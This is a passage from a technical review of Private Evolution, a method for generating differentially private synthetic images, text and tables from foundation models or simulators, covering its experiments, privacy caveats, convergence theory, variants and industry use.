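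The FID scores may also overstate the quality of PE's images, since PE selected them by their Inception embeddings and FID is calculated from the same embeddings. Lin and colleagues acknowledged this possible bias. PE still worked well when they replaced Inception with CLIP, another network, so the bias probably doesn't explain most of PE's lead. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warned more generally that FID is easy to manipulate, for instance by changing the number of samples. The classifier results are better evidence that the images are useful.

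PE also needs plenty of private records, because the votes have to stand out from the noise. When the team cut CIFAR10 to 5,000 images, FID rose from 7.87 to 18.60.

### Medical images and cats

Camelyon17 is a harder test and closer to the data people want to protect. It contains 302,436 microscope images of lymph node tissue, labeled by whether they show cancer. The team used the same ImageNet model, so the model's training data differed greatly from the private data.

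A classifier trained on PE's images was right 80.33% of the time at ε = 10, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper's introduction instead gives 79.56% at ε = 7.58.) The classifier based on DP fine-tuning had reached 91.1% at ε = 10, so PE's classifier was wrong about twice as often. The best classifier trained on the real images reached 96.5%.

PE could get this far with a model trained on everyday photographs because a diffusion model can in theory produce any image, though most with a tiny probability. PE only needs some initial samples that are slightly closer to tissue than the rest, and it can build on those. The model keeps each image's ImageNet label through all its variations, and 54.4% of the final images were labeled "honeycomb". Most of the others were labeled "velvet" or "roundworm".

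The images from a similar run had an FID of 10.66 and looked much like real tissue. The gap in accuracy suggests that the images lacked some of the detail that separates cancerous from healthy tissue. Fine-tuning can teach a model such detail, whereas PE can only search among what the model already produces. Lin and colleagues conceded that training is better when there is enough private data and no public model close to it, at least if only privacy and quality matter.

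For the last experiment, the team photographed two cats, Cookie and Doudou, and made a dataset of 100 pictures of each. The pictures had never been online, so they could not have been in the training data of Stable Diffusion, the larger model used here. The prompt was "A photo of ragdoll cat". After 13 rounds, with ε = 6.62 and δ = 0.001, the generated cats had the right colours and markings, but their poses varied less than in the real photographs.

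The cat experiment shows that PE can run on 100 high-resolution images, which earlier DP methods had not attempted. It's weak evidence about privacy. DP hides whether any one photograph was in the dataset, but all 100 show the same cat, and PE reproduced its appearance. If the photographs were of a person, that person's appearance would be what needed protection. Lin and colleagues called these "toy datasets" and judged the results by eye, without a score.

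### What the guarantee leaves out

PE's guarantee covers only the records that vote, not the data that the model's developer trained on. A model that memorised someone's photograph could still reproduce it in a dataset labelled DP. Tramèr and colleagues argue that calling such systems privacy-preserving is misleading, because people may consider some information sensitive even if it is publicly accessible online. Lin and colleagues accept the technical point but treat the training data as the responsibility of whoever released it or trained the model.

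The gap can affect the private records too. If a hospital's images had already leaked onto the web and into the model's training data, running PE on them would not undo that exposure. Lin and colleagues therefore advise using closed models only with records the owner has never shared or posted.

The reported ε also leaves out the privacy loss from choosing settings. The team tried several noise levels and thresholds on the private data and plotted the best results, and choosing settings this way can reveal something about the data. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) cites a result that random search over settings can triple ε when δ is zero. PE's δ is not zero, so the result doesn't apply directly, but tripling 0.67 would give about 2. That would still be far below 32, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had left out the same privacy loss. The omission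 matters more for a hospital that needs to state its real ε than for the comparison between the methods.

### Does PE converge?

Lin and colleagues also tried to prove that PE's output approaches the private data. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the points of one dataset must move to turn it into the other.

Their proof starts with the case where there is no noise and the model makes L variations of the sample nearest to a private record, at each of several sizes. With probability at least one half, one of the variations reduces the distance to the record by a factor of 1 − (log L)/(4d), where d is the number of dimensions of the embedding. Repeating this brings a sample close to each private record in a number of rounds roughly proportional to d.

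To deal with noise, Lin and colleagues assumed that the dataset contains B identical copies of every private record. All the copies vote for the same sample, so if B is much larger than √(d · log(1/δ))/ε, their votes outweigh the noise and PE behaves as if there were none. Real datasets rarely contain so many copies. Lin and colleagues defended the assumption as a stand-in for clusters of similar records, which tend to vote for the same sample while the samples are still far away, but acknowledged that with exact copies, a simpler DP method could recover the data exactly.

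González, Fanti and Ramdas (2025), in *Private Evolution Converges*, showed that the original style of proof requires the copies. That proof shows that every private record has a synthetic record within a distance η. Without copies, any method that achieves this with δ = 0 needs an ε at least on the order of d · log(1/η), where d is the dimension of the embedding. With thousands of dimensions, that ε is too large to give useful privacy.

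They instead bounded the average error and needed no copies. For n private records spread over a region of diameter D, the expected Wasserstein distance is at most about

d · D · (√log(1/δ) / (nε))^(1/d),

leaving out slowly growing factors. As González and colleagues state in the conference version, this requires the right settings, a convex and bounded region of possible data, and variations that consist of added Gaussian noise. Their algorithm also differs from the practical one in one step. Where PE applies a threshold, which could in the worst case delete every vote, theirs finds the valid set of proportions closest to the noisy counts.

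The exponent 1/d makes the bound very weak in high dimensions. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many records in two dimensions, about 1,000 times in ten, and 2^128 times in 128. Inception embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, yet PE converged on CIFAR10 and Camelyon17 in about 20 rounds. The theorem proves that PE eventually works even on the worst possible dataset, but it doesn't explain why PE worked on these two datasets.

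Each round of Private Evolution brings the samples closer to the private data but also adds error from noise and random selection. In two-dimensional simulations, González and colleagues found that poor starting samples needed many rounds, while samples that already matched the private data did best with none. More rounds can therefore make the synthetic data worse as well as less private.

PE is probably fast because realistic images fill only a small part of the embedding space. A model's variations of a realistic photograph are also realistic, so PE never searches the rest. Lin and colleagues suggested this in 2023 and found that variations of CIFAR10 images differed along far fewer than 2,048 dimensions. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) proved a version of this idea in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*. If the model's outputs have intrinsic dimension k,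 and its variations are likely enough to move towards the private data, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of records, whatever the size of the embedding. This is a great improvement, but even at k = 15, halving the error would take about 33,000 times as many records.

McMillan and colleagues also found that PE can lose a whole group of private records. Suppose 70% of the records form one cluster and 30% another, and PE keeps three samples, two in the larger cluster and one in the smaller. If PE makes two variations of each, the four candidates in the larger cluster each get 17.5% of the votes and the two in the smaller each get 15%. A later version of PE keeps the candidates with the most votes, so it would drop the smaller cluster. The original version draws candidates at random, weighted by votes, so it would have a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of dropping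 the smaller cluster in each round. If the model's variations can't cross from one cluster to the other, the loss is permanent.

With thousands of samples, random drawing is very unlikely to lose a cluster as large as 30%, but small groups remain at risk. Some of this risk is unavoidable, since no DP method can reliably reproduce a group of only a few records. McMillan and colleagues showed that the rest comes from a flaw in how PE selects samples. Their variant also considers where the candidates lie, and it provably keeps every cluster that is large enough and well separated if PE starts with a sample near each one.

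## Using Private Evolution for text, simulators and tables

PE needs only a way to generate random records and to make variations of a given record, so it isn't limited to photographs. A language model can do both for text, an ordinary computer program can do both for some images, and random numbers are enough for many tables. The choice between PE and training a model with DP depends mostly on how closely the available generator's output can resemble the private data.

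### Text

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024) adapted PE to text in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* and called the result Aug-PE. Lin was the second of twelve authors. Aug-PE uses the same voting and privacy calculation as PE for images.

To get random samples, the program prompts a language model for a text such as a restaurant review. For variety, GPT-3.5 first lists subcategories such as steakhouses and bistros, and each prompt includes one chosen at random. To make a variation, the program either prompts the model to rephrase a text or blanks out some words and prompts the model to fill them in. It also picks a tone at random, such as "in a creative way". Filling in blanks worked better with GPT-3.5. The older GPT-2 often left the blanks in place and did better at rephrasing.

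Text also varies in length, which the images did not. Most reviews are short and a few are very long, so a high limit on output length wastes money and a low one rules out the long reviews. Aug-PE counts the words in each sample, adds a random number (which can be negative) to the count, and asks for a variation of that length. The votes then favour samples whose lengths match the private data. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the lengths of the synthetic reviews were close to the real ones, apart from a cluster near the minimum length the team had set.

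The team also changed how PE selects samples. The original version's random draws produce many duplicates, so Aug-PE keeps the samples with the most votes, makes several variations of each, and includes the kept samples in the next round of voting. It drops lookahead because a language model's variations can differ so much that their average no longer represents the original text. With GPT-2 and no privacy noise, these changes raised the accuracy of a classifier that predicts Yelp ratings from 44.9% to 67.5%. However, McMillan and colleagues later showed that keeping only the top samples can drop a small cluster of private records.

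Xie and colleagues tested Aug-PE on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, 8,396 reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2023, and 75,316 medical abstracts from PubMed. They chose the last two because those texts appeared after the language models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on the synthetic text and tested on real text, at ε = 1. The PubMed task was to predict the next word. The first column of figures is for GPT-3.5's initial samples, which used no private data beyond the labels.

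| Task | GPT-3.5, no votes | DP fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large | Aug-PE, GPT-2 Large | Aug-PE, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: rating | 62.3% | 68.7% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Yelp: type of business | 73.7% | 74.6% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| ICLR: research area | 34.4% | 38.6% | 38.1% | 41.9% |
| ICLR: rating | 42.0% | 32.1% | 32.0% | 43.1% |
| PubMed: next word | 31.9% | 31.1% | 27.2% | 32.4% |

With the same generator, Aug-PE roughly matched DP fine-tuning on Yelp and ICLR but did clearly worse on PubMed, probably because GPT-2 had seen little medical writing. With GPT-3.5, which nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune with DP, Aug-PE did better on the two harder datasets. Much of that advantage came from GPT-3.5 itself. Before any votes from the private data were used, its samples already beat the fine-tuned GPT-2 on PubMed and on ICLR ratings, and the votes then added only 0.5 and 1.1 points. The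 votes helped more with predicting research areas, raising accuracy by 7.5 points, but it remained far below the 65.1% of a classifier trained on the real reviews without privacy.

Both generators are long out of date, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The difference in computing time may remain relevant for longer. DP fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large took 1,771 GPU hours to produce 100,000 Yelp reviews, nearly all of it for training, while Aug-PE took between 27 and 139 GPU hours, depending on the number of variations.

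### When no foundation model fits

*DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Lin co-authored, compared PE with eleven methods that train a model. The team gave the methods the same public data and, where possible, the same model designs. They also corrected a weakness in earlier tests. The papers on PE and four other methods had used the real test images to pick the best classifier, which can inflate accuracy.

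PE came last of the twelve methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 1, a classifier trained on PE's images was right 27.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 10%. PE's model had been trained on ImageNet's photographs of animals, plants and objects, and most of the images it produced contained no recognisable digit. Raising ε to 10 increased accuracy only to 32.7%, so noise was not the main problem. Unlike the other methods, PE can't change its model's weights to fit the digits.

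This distribution shift matters less when the private images are closer to ordinary photographs. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, PE had the third-best FID but ranked only tenth in the accuracy of classifiers at telling men from women. PE had shown the same pattern on Camelyon17.

In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues, 2025), the team replaced the foundation model with a simulator, meaning any program that generates data without a neural network. They called this Sim-PE. For MNIST, they used a short program that draws text in various fonts. Such a program has settings, and Sim-PE treats them in two ways:

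- **Numerical settings**, such as the angle of a digit, have an order. To make a variation, Sim-PE changes the value by a small random amount.
- **Categorical settings**, such as the font, have no order. Sim-PE usually keeps the value but sometimes replaces it with a random one.

Random samples come from choosing every setting at random. At first the program drew digits of the wrong size, angle and thickness, and often the wrong digit, so a classifier trained on them was right only 11.6% of the time. After the usual voting with the private images, accuracy rose to 89.1% at ε = 1. Each call to the drawing program took under 30 seconds on a CPU, compared with over 2,400 seconds on a GPU for the diffusion model.

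Companies often release a simulator's images but not the program. Sim-PE can then draw random samples from the released images and use each image's near neighbours as its variations. For CelebA, the team used 1.2 million computer-generated faces. Sim-PE starts with a small random selection of these, then searches only among the neighbours of faces that score well when the private photographs vote. Voting on all 1.2 million at once would work badly, because noise alone would give about 600,000 faces a positive count.

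The table compares the results at ε = 1. The last row takes the best trained method on each measure.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST FID | CelebA accuracy | CelebA FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE with an ImageNet model | 27.9% | 48.8 | 70.5% | 23.4 |
| Sim-PE | 89.1% | 20.7 | 80.0% | 24.7 |
| Best trained method | 94.5% | 7.6 | 90.8% | 11.4 |

Sim-PE therefore lets PE work without a foundation model suited to the data, but only where there is a suitable simulator. A program that draws digits already contains most of what there is to know about digits, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that setting Sim-PE against trained methods is not an equal comparison. With a poor simulator for CelebA, a generator of cartoon avatars, accuracy was 62.6%, barely above the 61.4% from always answering "female".

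The avatars were still useful as a starting point. When PE began with them and then switched to the diffusion model, FID fell to 15.0, better than with either generator alone. The avatars had eyes, noses and outlines in the right places, which the ImageNet model rarely produced on its own.

Simulators also let PE generate a different kind of data from what it was given. In one test, the private records showed how a simulated cart moved while balancing a pole, and Sim-PE generated rules for steering the cart. At ε = 1, the share of rules that succeeded or failed in line with their labels rose from about 50% at the start to 76%. At ε = 8, it reached 96%.

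### Tables

In *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?*, Swanberg, McKenna and colleagues (2025) at Google tested whether language models' broad knowledge of the world helps in generating artificial tables, such as census or hospital records. They tried a version of PE and simpler methods that query the model only once. They found that access to a powerful language model did not always improve on established methods that work without one.

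Those established methods rely on marginals, which are counts for a few columns at a time, such as the number of people in each combination of age group and occupation. The program adds noise to the counts and then builds a table that fits them. This works well if most relations in the data involve only two or three columns. Relations among many columns are harder to capture because the number of possible marginals grows rapidly as each one covers more columns. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs but 15,504 sets of five, and every marginal the program measures uses some of the privacy budget.

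Tran, Backurs and colleagues, including Lin, built an extreme test of this in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026). Each record had several random numbers and a label that depended on whether the count of positive numbers was odd or even. Someone who knows all but one of the numbers still has only a 50% chance of guessing the label, so a marginal that leaves out a single column contains no information about it. With five columns at ε = 1, classifiers trained on data from the established methods did no better than guessing, even though the team let those methods measure all the columns together. Classifiers trained on data from the team's own method, Tab-PE, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.8.

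Tab-PE uses no foundation model. It fills the first table with random values, then makes variations by shifting numbers slightly and occasionally replacing categories, with smaller changes in later rounds. Each private record casts one vote, for the artificial record nearest to it across all columns, so the noise in each count doesn't have to grow with the number of columns. Early rounds draw records at random in proportion to their votes, which moves the whole table towards the private data quickly, and later rounds keep the records with the most votes.

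On real data, the team looked for tables where complex classifiers do much better than simple ones, a sign that relations among many columns matter. On one of the two, Artificial Characters, a classifier trained on Tab-PE's data was 49.4% accurate at ε = 1. The best rival reached 40.4%, and AIM, the strongest established method overall, reached 23.2%. Training on the real data gave 80.8%, so Tab-PE also lost a lot of accuracy. On the other, which records people's physical activity, Tab-PE reached 63.7% and AIM 59.5%.

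AIM was about one percentage point better on the tables that researchers normally use, where simple relations dominate. Tran and colleagues explain why with a two-column table where half the records are 00 and half are 11. A method that only matches each column's totals could produce equal numbers of 01 and 10, which would make every record wrong even though the totals are exact. Tab-PE might produce 60% 00 and 40% 11, which keeps the relation but gets the totals slightly wrong. A method based on marginals, such as AIM, is therefore a better fit for someone who mainly needs accurate totals.

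Tab-PE also ran 28 times faster than AIM in one comparison. Its results show that PE can work well on tables, but not that language models help, so they do not contradict Swanberg and colleagues' finding. The language model may even have been a hindrance. When Tran and colleagues treated shrunken MNIST images as a table of 196 columns, Tab-PE reached 54% accuracy at ε = 1, about twice what PE had achieved with a diffusion model. This suggests that using a badly matched model can be worse than using none, although the comparison is rough because the two tests used different image sizes.

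*PE-means* (Humphries, Lin and Yekhanin, 2026) adapted PE to k-means clustering, which sorts points into k groups around central points. It improved the clustering loss by an average of 26% over the best earlier private methods.

### When there are few private records

Neither Sim-PE nor Tab-PE solves PE's problem with small datasets. If 100 private records vote among 50 samples, each sample gets two votes on average, and noise with a standard deviation of 8, as in the earlier privacy example, easily hides differences of that size. With 100,000 records, each sample would average 2,000 votes, and the same noise would hardly matter.

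In *PCEvolve*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that small datasets are especially common in specialised fields such as healthcare and industry, where private synthetic data would be most useful. Their version of PE also uses contrasts between classes, so selection doesn't depend only on which sample is nearest to each record. A simpler remedy is to generate fewer samples, which concentrates the votes. At ε = 1, Tab-PE worked best when it generated 10% to 20% as many records as the private table contained.

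DP training also does poorly on small datasets. When Xie and colleagues trained a small language model directly on 2,000 PubMed abstracts at ε = 1, it predicted 0.6% of next words correctly, compared with 30.4% when they used all 75,316 abstracts.

### The library and its use at Microsoft and Apple

Microsoft publishes DPSDA, an open-source Python library for PE. It comes with several foundation models and simulators, and users can add their own. According to Microsoft's documentation for the library, *What is Private Evolution?*, Microsoft and Apple have adopted PE. The companies' own accounts support this to different degrees.

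*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a very similar procedure that Apple uses to improve its email features. Apple generates many artificial emails, such as invitations to play tennis, and sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the embeddings with those of a few recent emails and reports which one is closest. The reports are noisy, so Apple learns which artificial emails are popular overall but not which one any device chose. Apple can then vary the most popular emails, for example by replacing tennis with football, and repeat the process.

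These are PE's steps, with the private records spread over many devices instead of held by one owner. But Apple describes the later rounds as optional, and a single round involves voting without evolution. Apple's article refers to "recent research" without naming PE, and gives no ε. Apple was already using the method in beta software and planned to use it soon for email summaries. Its researchers knew of PE, since Sivakanth Gopi, one of PE's inventors, presented it at Apple's 2025 privacy workshop.

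The evidence that Microsoft uses PE is weaker. Lin and colleagues cite Microsoft Research's *The Crossroads of Innovation and Privacy* (2024), a post that Lin co-wrote with four colleagues. It explains PE, Aug-PE and two other private methods but names no Microsoft product that uses them. Microsoft may well use PE internally, but the post only shows that it has researched the method.

The post is more useful for its general view of synthetic data. Its five authors expect synthetic data to help organisations comply with privacy law and train models where real data is scarce or too sensitive. They also warn that it may not cover the range of real situations, and that data from language models can make later models less accurate and more biased. Private methods for text were limited to fairly short passages at the time.

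PE and DP fine-tuning both use the private records, so the post oversimplifies when it says that synthetic data helps with regulation because it doesn't require user data. The argument works for text written by a model that has never seen those records.

### Choosing between PE and DP training

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (journal version July 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, describes DP fine-tuning as the best source of private text when there is enough data and computing power. It presents PE as an alternative that avoids the computation needed for training, and notes that marginal-based methods still dominate for tables. The table below combines this advice with the results above.

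| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Text, with many records, ample computing power and a model open to training | DP fine-tuning |
| Text, with a closed model or little computing power | Aug-PE |
| Images similar to those a public model already makes | PE |
| Images unlike those of any public model | DP training, or Sim-PE if there is a good simulator and training is too costly |
| Tables with mostly simple relations | A marginal-based method such as AIM |
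| Tables where relations among many columns matter | Tab-PE |

It's worth generating samples without the private records before using any privacy budget. On PubMed, samples generated this way came within half a point of Aug-PE. If the samples look nothing like the private data, as with MNIST, more rounds of PE are unlikely to help, and the user needs a different generator or DP training.

Direct DP training produced better classifiers than synthetic data did on CIFAR10, but on the text datasets it never beat Aug-PE with GPT-3.5 at ε = 1. Synthetic data makes more sense when people want more than a classifier and need to inspect the records, share them or use them for several purposes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* advises testing synthetic data with simulated privacy attacks before using it in any of these ways, even when it has a DP guarantee.
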